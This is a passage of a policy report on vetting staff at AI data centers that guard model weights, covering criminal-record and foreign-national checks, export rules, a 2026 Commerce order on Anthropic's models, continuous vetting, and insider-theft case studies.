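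A license condition could let operators ask about criminal history at the start of hiring and exempt them from the state's fair-chance procedure, but an applicant would still get a copy of the background report before being refused. If the regulator copied the list of disqualifying crimes used for airport workers, a felony theft conviction would exclude the applicant automatically. Under the model used for nuclear plants, a reviewing official could still grant access.

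### Criminal-record checks in Europe

In the United States, an employer may usually check criminal records if it follows the required procedure. In the European Union, Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to process criminal-record data only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. A signed consent form does not replace that authorization, and regulators doubt that an applicant who wants the job can consent freely.

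In the Netherlands, an applicant asks the government for a certificate of conduct. Officials compare the applicant's record with the risks of the job and issue or refuse the certificate, without sending the employer a list of convictions. The technician's theft conviction would count heavily for a job handling drives but might not matter for one in the canteen. The Dutch system protects his privacy better than the American one does, but the operator can't weigh the conviction against what it knows about his work.

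Rules the European Commission adopted in 2024 under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive require cloud and data-center service providers to verify employees' backgrounds, as far as feasible, where the role makes it necessary. A provider still needs a basis in national law for any criminal-record search. The directive's definition of a data-center service excludes sites that a company runs only for itself, so a lab that trained only its own models in its own building might not have this duty.

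## Vetting foreign nationals

A US data center might receive applications from a Canadian network engineer on a work visa, a Chinese storage specialist on a visa, and a permanent resident from India. None of them can get an ordinary security clearance. Other laws distinguish between them, though all three may be equally trustworthy. Export rules can restrict what the two visa holders, but not the permanent resident, learn at work. The main federal law against citizenship discrimination in hiring generally protects only the permanent resident.

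### How many AI workers come from abroad

The best figures are for researchers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had been undergraduates in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

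Neither figure measures citizenship. Many of these researchers have become US citizens, and an American who studied at Oxford counts as foreign-educated. AI companies don't publish figures for their own staff.

Nobody appears to publish a comparable figure for data-center technicians. Foreign-born workers made up about 19 percent of the US labor force in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and roughly half of all US immigrants are citizens. If the illustrative site's 160 privileged staff matched those averages, about 30 would be foreign-born, and about 15 of them would be noncitizens. The real numbers could vary a lot by region.

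Technicians probably also differ from researchers in immigration status. Many foreign researchers hold H-1B visas, which are for jobs that normally require a specialized degree. Hardware technicians often don't need such a degree, so most noncitizen technicians are likely to be permanent residents, refugees or other people with a general work permit. A citizens-only rule would exclude all of them, while export rules would not affect the permanent residents and refugees.

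### Clearances and nuclear-plant access

A noncitizen who needs classified information can sometimes get a limited access authorization instead of a clearance. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* describes this as a rare exception for people with an unusual or urgently needed skill, generally when nobody with a clearance is available.

The authorization goes no higher than Secret, covers one program or project, and ends when that work ends, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. Before applying, the company needs either a written government decision that the person may see the information or an export license approved by the State Department. The official responsible for the contract must endorse the application, and DCSA wants an approved plan for controlling the person's access. The person then goes through a Tier 5 investigation, the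 kind used for Top Secret clearances. If the person sees classified information outside the project, DCSA treats that information as compromised.

An operator could not staff a shift this way, because its technicians need no classified information and their work has no end date. A license condition that simply required clearances would exclude a technician who had lived in the United States for 20 years with a green card. If Congress created a new category of vetting for data centers, it could make permanent residents eligible, since investigators can check 20 years of American records as easily for a permanent resident as for a citizen.

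Nuclear plants can already give noncitizens unescorted access. The plant runs its usual checks and also confirms the applicant's immigration status.

Immigration checks at nuclear plants have sometimes failed. NRC's *Personnel Access Authorization Requirements for Non-Immigrant Foreign Nationals* (2026), a reminder sent to plants in February, describes a person who used a fraudulent Social Security number and alien registration card to enter the protected and vital areas of a reactor site. That case led to a warning in 2002. In 2017, investigators found that plants had given access to several foreign workers whose immigration status did not allow them to work there.

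The reminder adds no new duty, but it explains what counts as a check. A plant can't rely only on what the applicant provides. It can compare the person's passport or visa with SAVE, a federal immigration database that is free for plants and usually returns results within minutes. If SAVE shows temporary permission to work, that is enough, and the plant doesn't need to confirm that the visa covers the particular job. If SAVE shows no permission to work, the plant should normally refuse access, though some business visitors may still qualify. In urgent cases, the plant can consider escorting the person instead.

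Nuclear plants get their SAVE accounts through an agreement with the NRC. Contractors have no access to SAVE, so the NRC points them to E-Verify, the government's system for confirming that new hires may work. A data-center operator would be in the same position as those contractors, though a compute regulator could arrange SAVE accounts for its licensees. An operator that joins E-Verify must use it for all new hires, not only those who seem foreign.

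Either database shows only that a person may live and work in the country, so a foreign intelligence officer with a valid visa would pass. Other checks are weaker for recent arrivals. The FBI's fingerprint search mainly covers US records, and the nuclear rule requires a plant to document its attempts to get foreign credit records, but not to obtain them. An engineer who arrived last year could therefore get access even though the checks turned up almost no records. The operator should treat missing records as a reason to delay or restrict access for anyone who can copy model weights.

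### Deemed exports and technology control plans

Export law can restrict a foreign employee even after the operator has decided to trust them. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A foreign person is anyone who is not a U.S. citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee.

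Two sets of export rules apply to foreign nationals. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian technology with military uses, including advanced chips, and are based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology and take into account every citizenship the person has ever held. An engineer who gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian is Canadian under the EAR, but both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR.

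Most data-center work probably releases little controlled technology. A technician who swaps a failed accelerator handles a controlled product without learning how to make one. The risk is greater for staff who read a vendor's confidential design files or test unreleased models. Just Security argues that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology, for instance when staff test it with questions about chemical weapons.

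If a release needs a license, the company applies separately for each employee and includes a resume, which officials use to judge whether the technology might reach someone else. The company must keep the employee away from the controlled work until officials decide.

Companies manage these limits with a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may reach controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Part 117, the rule for cleared contractors, also requires many companies with foreign owners to have a plan. According to the eCFR, the plan must keep noncitizen employees and visitors from information they are not authorized to see, through measures such as distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas.

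At the illustrative site, a plan might let a Brazilian network engineer's badge open the network rooms but not the vendor's repair lab, and block her account from opening chip design files. If her job includes using an unreleased model, the operator should log her prompts and the model's responses. Just Security recommends this because a log of opened files would miss information that the model generates on demand.

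A plan written only to comply with export law would not be enough to protect the weights, because it would place no limits on citizens or permanent residents, however little the operator knew about them.

### "Substantive contacts" and Chinese nationals

Section 126.18 of ITAR, *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* (eCFR), lets a foreign company that has lawfully received US defense technology share it with employees of other nationalities. The company can rely on a clearance from its own government, or it can vet those employees by their ties, screening them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, including China.

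Substantive contacts include regular travel to the country, continuing contact with its agents or citizens, business relationships, and a home or salary there. Nationality alone doesn't bar anyone. But if an employee has such contacts, the rule presumes a risk that the technology will be diverted, unless the State Department decides otherwise.

The exemption doesn't cover a US company's staff in the United States. A data center could use the exemption's questions to vet its staff, but it couldn't rely on the exemption to share military technology with them.

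The questions about foreign ties would also need adapting. A storage engineer who calls her parents in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with Chinese citizens, as do most recent immigrants from China. If those calls count against her, the test of ties effectively becomes a test of nationality. An undisclosed salary from a Chinese university, or a contract that obliges her to bring her work back to China, is a much better reason for concern.

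Chinese nationals are the hardest case, partly because of the licensing rules. The EAR lets companies release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a license, but has no comparable exception for China. Under ITAR, the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. An AI company can't always predict whether a model's answer will fall under ITAR, so Just Security suggests keeping some employees out of tests designed to draw out weapons information, rather than away from models altogether.

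Chinese nationals are also hard to investigate. A US investigator can't expect Chinese police or a state-owned employer to reveal that an applicant works for Chinese intelligence. Even a careful study of an engineer's character would not remove the risk that an honest engineer will face pressure later. Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the government can reach relatives who still live in China.

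### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access the company's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

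The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, because it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice.

Whether the order applied to a staff member depended on immigration status, not birthplace. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher at Anthropic, was exempt because he has a green card, despite rumors that he could no longer use the models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. Colleagues on work visas were not exempt. DW, citing the New York Times, noted that employees in allied countries such as Canada and Britain could also lose access.

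Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw the letter. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that other public models could do the same things. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). None of these accounts includes an accusation against an Anthropic employee.

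The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that certain exports need a license, and before the June order it had often done so for chip sales to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

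On June 26, a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place and reserved Lutnick's right to change the terms. On June 30, the department withdrew the remaining controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which specifically included deemed exports. Foreign staff had lost access to Mythos 5 for 14 days and to Fable 5 for at least 18.

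No general rule on foreign employees' access to models appears to have followed. In August, Senate Democrats criticized the administration's lack of clarity on AI governance (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). In November, the Commerce Department's export bureau issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, which it says is meant to stop people from evading export restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). An operator whose administrators log in from abroad should check whether the rule affects them, although it was not presented as a rule about vetting.

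The department could send a similar letter about another company's models. Suppose three of the illustrative site's 20 administrators and ten of its 80 technicians are foreign persons, and an order bars them from every system that holds the weights. The site could cope with losing the technicians, since it would have eight working pairs on duty instead of nine. It would have more trouble if one of the three administrators were the only person on the night shift who could approve releasing a key.

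An operator should therefore know which of its privileged staff are foreign persons, be able to suspend their permissions within hours, and make sure no essential task depends on them alone.

### "Digital escorts" on Pentagon cloud systems

Pentagon rules barred foreign engineers from working directly on Pentagon cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified military data. For years, Microsoft had such engineers work through "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances who entered the commands for them. The news organization ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that some of these engineers were in China.

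An engineer would describe a task, such as changing a firewall or fixing a bug, and the escort would paste the engineer's commands into the system. Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. Some were former military personnel who had little programming experience and earned not much more than the minimum wage. One escort told ProPublica that the escorts trusted that the engineers' work wasn't malicious but couldn't tell whether it was.

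The escorts had passed a government background check, but they could not judge the commands they were entering. An engineer in China could have hidden harmful code in a routine fix, and the cleared escort would have installed it.

Within days of the report, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support Pentagon cloud systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review. In August 2025, Hegseth announced that the department had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, wanted an outside audit of the program, and was investigating whether the engineers had left anything harmful in the code. The Pentagon then barred its cloud vendors from using staff in China and required detailed logs of work by other foreign engineers. That December, Congress passed a law banning access from China and other adversary countries.

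Neither the audit nor the investigation appears to have led to a public finding of sabotage. This is only mildly reassuring, because the escorts might not have noticed sabotage.

The new restrictions depend largely on where an engineer works. A data-center operator could adopt the same test for remote administration, because location is easier to check than loyalty. Chinese officials can question an engineer in Shenzhen in person, and US police can't arrest that engineer. A Chinese citizen who works in Virginia poses a different and smaller risk.

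### The law against citizens-only hiring

An operator that responds to these risks by advertising for "US citizens only" may break the law. Section 1324b of Title 8 of the US Code bars employers with more than three employees from firing or refusing to hire a protected person because of their citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents, although permanent residents can lose this protection if they wait too long to apply for citizenship. Workers on temporary visas are not protected from this kind of discrimination.

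The main exception is for discrimination that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. Export rules rarely qualify, because they treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum the same as citizens.

| Applicant | Security clearance | Unescorted access at a nuclear plant | Export license for controlled technology | Protection under section 1324b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
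| Citizen born in China | Can apply | Can apply | Not needed | Yes |
| Permanent resident | Limited access only | Can apply | Not needed | Usually |
| Refugee or person with asylum | Limited access only | Can apply | Not needed | Yes |
| Worker on a temporary visa | Limited access only | Can apply if their status allows | May be needed | No |

The Justice Department has settled several cases with companies that handled restricted work. Most had misunderstood what export rules required.

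| Company | Year | What the department said it did | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford Chance, a law firm | 2018 | Kept noncitizens and dual citizens off a document-review project | $132,000 |
| Honda Aircraft | 2019 | Limited job advertisements to citizens, or to citizens and permanent residents | $44,626 |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2021 | Considered only citizens for 12 mechanic jobs | $37,008 |
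| General Motors | 2023 | Made permanent residents show a foreign passport | $365,000 |

These penalties are small compared with a data center's budget. Settlements over favoring foreign workers have been much larger. Facebook agreed in 2021 to pay up to $14.25 million, and Apple agreed in 2023 to pay up to $25 million, over claims that they had made it harder for US workers to apply for jobs meant for visa holders seeking green cards.

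Enforcement also changes with the administration. In 2023, the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had wrongly cited export rules to turn away refugees and people granted asylum. The department dropped the case in 2025. But the statute has not changed, and rejected applicants can file their own complaints.

Section 1324b covers hiring and firing, so an operator that moves a permanent resident to less sensitive work may not violate it. Other laws could still apply. Under Title VII, for example, an operator can't reject a US citizen for having been born in China. Some courts also let noncitizens sue under section 1981, a civil rights law that covers working conditions as well as hiring.

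In the General Motors case, the company had combined its export check with the form used to verify that a new hire may legally work. An operator should keep the two separate and ask every applicant for a restricted job the same question about whether they belong to one of the groups that export rules exempt. The operator doesn't need to know which group.

A compute license could require citizenship for certain jobs. The regulator should put the requirement in a regulation and name the jobs, so that the operator falls within the exception. An instruction to "prefer US persons" would leave the operator to defend its own interpretation in court.

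### Exclusion by nationality or judgment of individual ties

The case for excluding some nationalities is that, even if most of their citizens are loyal, a few may be open to pressure, investigators can't tell which ones, and nobody can recover a stolen copy of the weights. A flat rule is also harder for a manager to bend when a post has been empty for months.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, makes a strong version of the security argument. Drawing on more than 100 interviews, it concludes that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading US lab, and it says that a large fraction of the labs' researchers are Chinese nationals. The report cites public cases of hacking and theft, but we can't tell from these how many employees take part or how often nationality would have identified them.

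The same report weakens the case for a simple ban. It notes that Chinese intelligence also uses US citizens with family, financial or other ties to China, and a nationality rule would let them through. The rule would also miss anyone with a convincing false identity, and Constantin reports that some applicants to Anthropic have used false identities. If the ban were published, a foreign intelligence service would also know which nationalities to recruit from to avoid it.

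Those who prefer to vet people individually argue that a person's contacts and conduct are better evidence of risk than their citizenship. They also worry about losing talent. Just Security points out that China recruits AI researchers through state programs, and that 72 percent of AI researchers educated in China now work at US institutions. If American companies shut these researchers out, some will take their skills to a competitor.

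The talent argument is weaker for a data center than for a research lab. A lab may be unable to replace a particular researcher, but the illustrative site needs only 20 administrators, and many people could do that job. The argument is stronger for specialist engineers from chip and network vendors, since a vendor may have only a few who understand a given fault.

The main weakness of judging people individually is missing evidence. A well-prepared agent will report no suspicious ties, and an investigator may have no independent way to check the agent's answers. A partial solution is to require a history that investigators can verify, whatever the person's nationality. The UK government generally looks for about five years of UK residence for its middle level of vetting and ten for its highest.

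A compute license could similarly require ten years of history that investigators can check for anyone able to copy the weights without a second person. Those years could include time in allied countries that answer requests for records. A 35-year-old Chinese citizen who has lived in the United States since age 18 would meet the requirement, but an American who spent eight of the past ten years working in Shenzhen would not, unless investigators found another way to check those eight years.

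Such a rule would still exclude more immigrants than people born in the United States, so the operator would want it written into a regulation in case of a discrimination claim. It also wouldn't protect an engineer's relatives from threats, so the site should still require two people to release a key, and should let staff report an approach from a foreign government without automatically losing their jobs.

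Most of the 80 technicians could be held to a lower standard. If no one acting alone can obtain usable weights, a confirmed work permit, a few years of checkable records, and questions about foreign pay and obligations would address the main risks. A search of government intelligence files would be most useful for applicants whose records are abroad, and it could help clear some people whom a nationality rule would reject.

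## Checking people after they have access, and what vetting has missed

A background investigation covers a person's life until the investigator closes the file, but someone who passes may still hold the same badge 20 years later. Clearance, nuclear and airport programs all check people again for this reason. These later checks cover different things, and some lead to action much faster than others.

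### When insiders decide to do harm

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a study from a Defense Department research center, examined 83 people arrested after November 1985 for taking the department's information or property and convicted by the end of 2017. In 74 cases, the researchers found no evidence that the person took the job in order to steal. The other nine may not all have planned to steal when they took the job, because that category also covered people who turned down promotions to keep their access.

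*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) also found, from 150 cases, that very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy. At least six of the 150 passed a security review while already spying. It recommended spending more of the vetting effort on people who already have access.

The first check can still be useful, because these studies cannot include the would-be spies whom investigators turned away or those whom nobody caught. AI companies that have had applicants with false identities may also face more planned infiltration than the Pentagon did.

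In many of the 209 cases in Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), a personal problem grew for months until one more event, such as another lawyer's bill during a divorce, pushed the person to act. Press and court records show an immediate financial crisis in 16 cases and a conflict at work or at home in another 16, and they probably leave out many more. In 20 of the 83 cases that Jaros and colleagues studied, a setback at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a clearance, contributed to the person's decision. Operators should therefore pay particular attention to privileged staff they have just disciplined.

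Many insiders also act quickly. The researchers could date 79 of the 83 cases, and 32 of those lasted two years or less. Even with rechecks every three years, a thief who starts a month after one could finish well before the next.

### Federal continuous vetting

The government uses continuous vetting, in which software searches records about people who already have clearances and alerts an analyst when something new appears. DCSA's service covers seven kinds of data, only some of which a private operator can get.

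| Data | What might cause an alert | Can a private operator get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal activity | An arrest in another state | Partly, from commercial court and jail records |
| Credit | A defaulted loan | Yes, with the person's permission and where state law allows |
| Public records | A bankruptcy | Yes |
| Suspicious financial activity | A bank's report of unexplained cash deposits | No |
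| Foreign travel | A trip the person didn't report | Only if the person reports it |
| Terrorism | A watchlist match | No |
| Eligibility | Another agency's decision to revoke a clearance | No |

The searches replaced the periodic reinvestigations that DCSA retired in June 2026. Requests for those had already fallen from 7,716 in the first three months of 2025 to 73 in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. People must still update their questionnaire every five years, and investigators can reopen a case if an alert points to a serious problem.

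The change can make some problems harder to detect. In a reinvestigation for a Top Secret clearance, an investigator talked to colleagues and neighbors, who might mention heavy drinking or a new foreign business partner. Software that searches records finds a problem only after someone has recorded it. But it can find an arrest within days or weeks, while the old system might have missed it for years.

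Continuous vetting can't detect most of what data-center operators fear. Copying a checkpoint or having dinner with a foreign intelligence officer leaves no trace in a credit file. Money troubles are also a weaker clue than people tend to assume. Money was the most common motive in the 83 cases, but Jaros and colleagues found few signs of financial pressure and attributed the motive to greed. About a third of Herbig's larger group had trouble with debt, and credit monitoring would have missed the rest.

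Coverage is also incomplete. By the spring of 2026, 78 percent of the vetted federal workforce was in the program, and the Performance Accountability Council expects to finish enrollment in September 2028. The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

#### How many alerts, and how fast

A DCSA official told the government's industry committee in September 2026 that about 948,000 contractor employees are enrolled, roughly a quarter of everyone in the program (Jamison reported the meeting). *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article from a job board for cleared workers, reports about 1.13 actionable alerts per 100 people per quarter in late 2025, counting only problems that nobody had already reported. At that rate, the illustrative site's 160 privileged staff would produce about seven such alerts a year, which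 one reviewing official could easily handle.

The Department of Homeland Security told the same committee that it handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter and rated 92 percent of them low-risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high. At the rate of 1.13 per 100, everyone in the program would produce only about 43,000 alerts. The department probably counts every raw match, including duplicates and problems it already knew about. An operator that buys a monitoring service should ask which kind of alert the price covers, because someone has to read them all.

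The department took 13 days on average to review an alert. Neither it nor DCSA appears to publish how long it takes to suspend someone's access. DCSA also has trouble reaching some of the people its alerts concern, and a contractor's security director asked it to involve companies' own security officers in resolving them. A data-center program should do that from the start. If the government learns that an administrator has been hiding trips abroad, the operator can restrict their access the same day, but only if someone tells it.

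### Rap Back

An ordinary fingerprint check shows a person's criminal record as of the day it is run. With Rap Back, the FBI keeps the fingerprints and notifies the subscriber when police anywhere in the country arrest the person and submit matching prints. The service matches prints instead of names, so it rarely confuses people who share a name.

Rap Back reports only what reaches the FBI. It misses arrests abroad and offenses for which police write a ticket without taking fingerprints, and some states participate more fully than others. An arrest is also only an allegation, and the charge may be dropped a week later.

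A private operator can't sign up for Rap Back on its own, because it lacks the legal authority that even a one-time FBI fingerprint check requires. Government-wide enrollment of cleared contractors' employees was due to begin only in March 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Congress could authorize Rap Back for data centers in the same law that authorizes the first fingerprint check. The law should also require operators to cancel the subscription when someone leaves, or the company will keep receiving notice of a former employee's arrests.

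Until then, an operator can pay a commercial service to search court and jail records, though these services don't cover every county. They match records by name and birth date, so a person should confirm each match before anyone loses access.

### Colleagues, supervisors and self-reporting at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants rely much more on people. Under 10 CFR 73.56, everyone with unescorted access must watch for behavior that could threaten the plant and report it. They take refresher training or pass an exam about every 12 months. A supervisor who receives a report must pass it promptly to the reviewing official, who reassesses the person reported. If the official has reason to doubt that person's trustworthiness, they must withdraw the person's access during the inquiry.

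Workers must also report their own arrests, charges, convictions and required court appearances, though not parking or speeding tickets. On the day the report arrives, the reviewing official must decide whether the worker keeps access. This is the shortest deadline in any of the programs, but it starts only when the worker reports. Hiding an arrest is a ground for removal, so workers have a reason to report even minor ones.

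Supervisors review each person every year. If a supervisor hasn't seen enough of someone to form an opinion, the supervisor must interview them. For a data center, this rule matters most for administrators who work from home, because their managers may know them only through chat messages.

Besides the criminal and credit rechecks every three or five years, people in critical jobs get a new psychological assessment every five years. If any of these checks is late, the plant must withdraw access until it is done. Access also ends for anyone who has been outside a vetting program for more than 30 consecutive days, for instance on a long leave without contact. A data center's badge system could enforce both deadlines automatically, so that no manager has to lock out a colleague.

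#### Whether colleagues report what they see

In 32 of the 83 Defense Department cases, someone noticed worrying behavior before the arrest, and in 23 of those, someone reported it. Jaros and colleagues also found that 21 people had talked about what they were doing with someone other than an accomplice or handler, usually a friend or coworker. Colleagues can therefore learn things that no database holds. But in most of the 83 cases, there is no record that anyone noticed anything.

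Many people dislike reporting a coworker. In a 1994 poll that Herbig describes, Americans split evenly between those who would report a security violation at once and those who would first ask the person to stop. In later focus groups, employees said they would report a coworker despite their reluctance if the behavior was serious and clearly linked to security. Researchers then used such groups to draw up a short list of acts that people could see the point of reporting, such as keeping classified material at home.

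An operator could write a similar list for its own site. It might include connecting an unapproved drive to a storage server, asking a colleague for their password, or trying to open a room unrelated to the person's job. A vague duty to report "unusual" people would bring in complaints about accents, religion and politics, which the reviewing official would have to sort through.

### What a private operator can use today

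An operator not bound by a license condition or government contract already has most of the vetting tools that rely on people, but few that rely on government records.

| Tool | Main blind spot | Time until access can stop | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal continuous vetting | Anything no record shows | Not published; 13 days' average review at one department | No, except for staff with clearances |
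| Rap Back | Everything except arrests and related records | Same day, once the notice reaches the operator | No |
| Commercial record monitoring | Counties it doesn't cover, all government-only data | A few days, allowing time to confirm the match | Yes, with consent and within state limits |
| Self-reporting | People who stay silent | Same day | Yes, with limits on questions about arrests |
| Colleagues' reports | Careful people and remote staff | Same day | Yes |
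| Yearly supervisor review | Changes between reviews | Up to a year | Yes |
| Repeat background checks | Changes between checks | Up to three or five years | Yes, within employment law |
| Logs of the operator's own systems | Drives and papers that leave by the door | Seconds, if the system can block the action | Yes |

California limits what employers can require staff to self-report. An employer there generally can't ask about an arrest that didn't lead to a conviction, unless the person is still awaiting trial. A nuclear-style rule requiring staff to report every arrest would need rewording, unless a federal license condition required the rule.

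The operator's own logs, in the last row, deserve more funding than they would get in most vetting programs, because only they record the theft itself. A log entry that shows an administrator copying a checkpoint at 3 a.m. is also much stronger evidence of risk than a late credit-card payment.

### Three insiders with clearances

Edward Snowden was a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor with a Top Secret clearance when he copied a huge number of classified files in 2012 and 2013 and gave them to journalists. Whatever the public gained from the disclosures, the agency had failed to stop an insider from taking its secrets. A private firm had reinvestigated Snowden for the government in 2011. A later government review, reported by the Wall Street Journal, found that the firm had not properly checked his account of an earlier security problem at the CIA and had learned little from anyone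 except his mother and his girlfriend.

A better reinvestigation of Snowden might have raised doubts, but it is hard to say that he would have lost his clearance. The nuclear program would have rechecked a network administrator every three years and asked his colleagues to watch him, but that probably wouldn't have been enough either. According to an NSA memo, one colleague typed a password into Snowden's computer at his request, and Snowden captured it. He has denied stealing passwords. The most important failure was technical, because his administrator's access let him copy files in bulk without anyone stopping him.

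Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a Secret clearance, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013. Seattle police had arrested him in 2004 for shooting out a car's tires, but the report the Navy received from his original clearance investigation did not mention the gun.

The last chance to stop Alexis came a few weeks before the attack, when he told police in Rhode Island that people were following him and sending vibrations into his body. His employer withdrew his access, restored it two days later and did not tell the Defense Department. Herbig notes that Alexis had also consulted medical and security staff about his mental health in the month before the shooting.

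The nuclear model would probably have worked better here. A contractor's supervisor would have had to pass the report to the plant's reviewing official, and the employer could not have restored access by itself. Today's continuous vetting might still have missed the warning, because the police in Rhode Island did not arrest him.

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents with an online chat group for about a year before the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He maintained computer networks at an intelligence unit and had a Top Secret clearance. The Defense Department had enrolled its cleared staff in continuous vetting by late 2021, but its record searches did not cover private chat groups.

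His colleagues had information about him that the databases lacked. They saw him taking notes on intelligence and reading material his job didn't require, and supervisors told him to stop. The Air Force's inspector general found that three people who knew most about it deliberately held back the full details, partly because they thought security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that officials could probably have stopped the leak several months earlier if any of the three had spoken up.

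The nuclear program's rules address this by requiring everyone to report and the reviewing official to act, but the airman's colleagues had a duty to report too. An operator can make reporting easier by showing staff that a report usually leads to a conversation and a log review, and rarely to dismissal. It can also restrict what network staff can read, which would have worked in the airman's case even if nobody had reported him.

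### A nuclear laborer and an airline ground worker

Sharif Mobley, an American from New Jersey, worked for contractors at several nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and passed their checks. He then moved to Yemen, where the authorities detained him in 2010 in a sweep for suspected members of al-Qaeda. He was later accused of killing a guard while trying to escape from a hospital. No court has convicted him of terrorism, and US officials reported no sign that he had harmed a plant.

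Coworkers told investigators afterwards that he had talked at work about holy war, but apparently nobody had reported it to the plants. Coworker reporting, the step that distinguishes the nuclear program from an ordinary background check, therefore failed. Government vetting would have helped only if an intelligence agency already knew about him. His views also seem to have hardened while he was working at the plants, so even a full clearance investigation at the start could have missed them.

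In August 2018, Richard Russell, a ground worker for Horizon Air, took an empty 76-seat aircraft from Seattle-Tacoma International Airport. He flew it for over an hour and died when it crashed on a small island. He had a valid airport badge and had passed his criminal check and TSA's assessment. The FBI found no link to terrorism, and nothing in its interviews with colleagues, friends and family suggested that he had planned to take the plane.

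It is hard to name a vetting step that failed. Airport workers are continually checked against the terrorist watchlist, but even without the gaps the 2015 audit found, he would not have been on it. A nuclear plant would have given him a psychological test when it hired him and trained his coworkers to notice distress. Either might have helped, but the FBI's interviews suggest there was little to notice.

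The weakness was that one badge holder, acting alone, could move an airliner with a tow tractor and start its engines. Data centers have equivalents, such as an administrator who can delete every checkpoint or a mechanic who can shut off cooling to the whole site.

### Two recent cases at technology companies

Opexus, a company that runs software and stores records for federal agencies, hired twin brothers as engineers in 2023 and 2024. Both had decade-old federal convictions for wire fraud and for hacking the State Department. Their history came to light in February 2025, when one applied for a job that required a check and another agency flagged both. *Closing Insider Threat Gaps* (MacGlashing), a sponsored article from a company that sells security-tracking software, describes the case.

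Opexus called a meeting to fire the two brothers. Minutes into the meeting, one of them allegedly used his login, which still worked, to delete between 33 and 96 government databases. He also allegedly copied about 1,800 files to a USB drive. Federal prosecutors charged both brothers that December.

Vetting and account removal both failed, and each has a known fix. A nuclear plant's reviewing official must consider the whole FBI record, which would have included the convictions. A clearance investigation would also have found them, but the power grid's seven-year search might not have gone back far enough. None of these checks would have mattered during the meeting, by which time the company should already have switched off the accounts.

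In the other case, a federal jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centers. Google hired him in 2019. According to the indictment, he began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022, and a Chinese company offered him a senior job a few weeks later. A check at hiring could not have revealed a theft that began three years afterwards.

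Prosecutors said Ding pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection. Later, while he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at work.

As a Chinese citizen, Ding could not have held an ordinary clearance, so the government model would have kept him out by excluding everyone in his position. A nuclear-style program might have caught him later. A yearly interview about outside work would have forced him to disclose the job offer or lie about it, and the colleague who scanned his badge would have been breaking a rule covered in their training. Tighter control of what a work laptop could upload would have been more reliable than either.

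### Four culprits and 500 innocent people

Simple arithmetic shows why it would be a mistake to remove everyone who displays a warning sign, though a manager may want to after reading cases like these.

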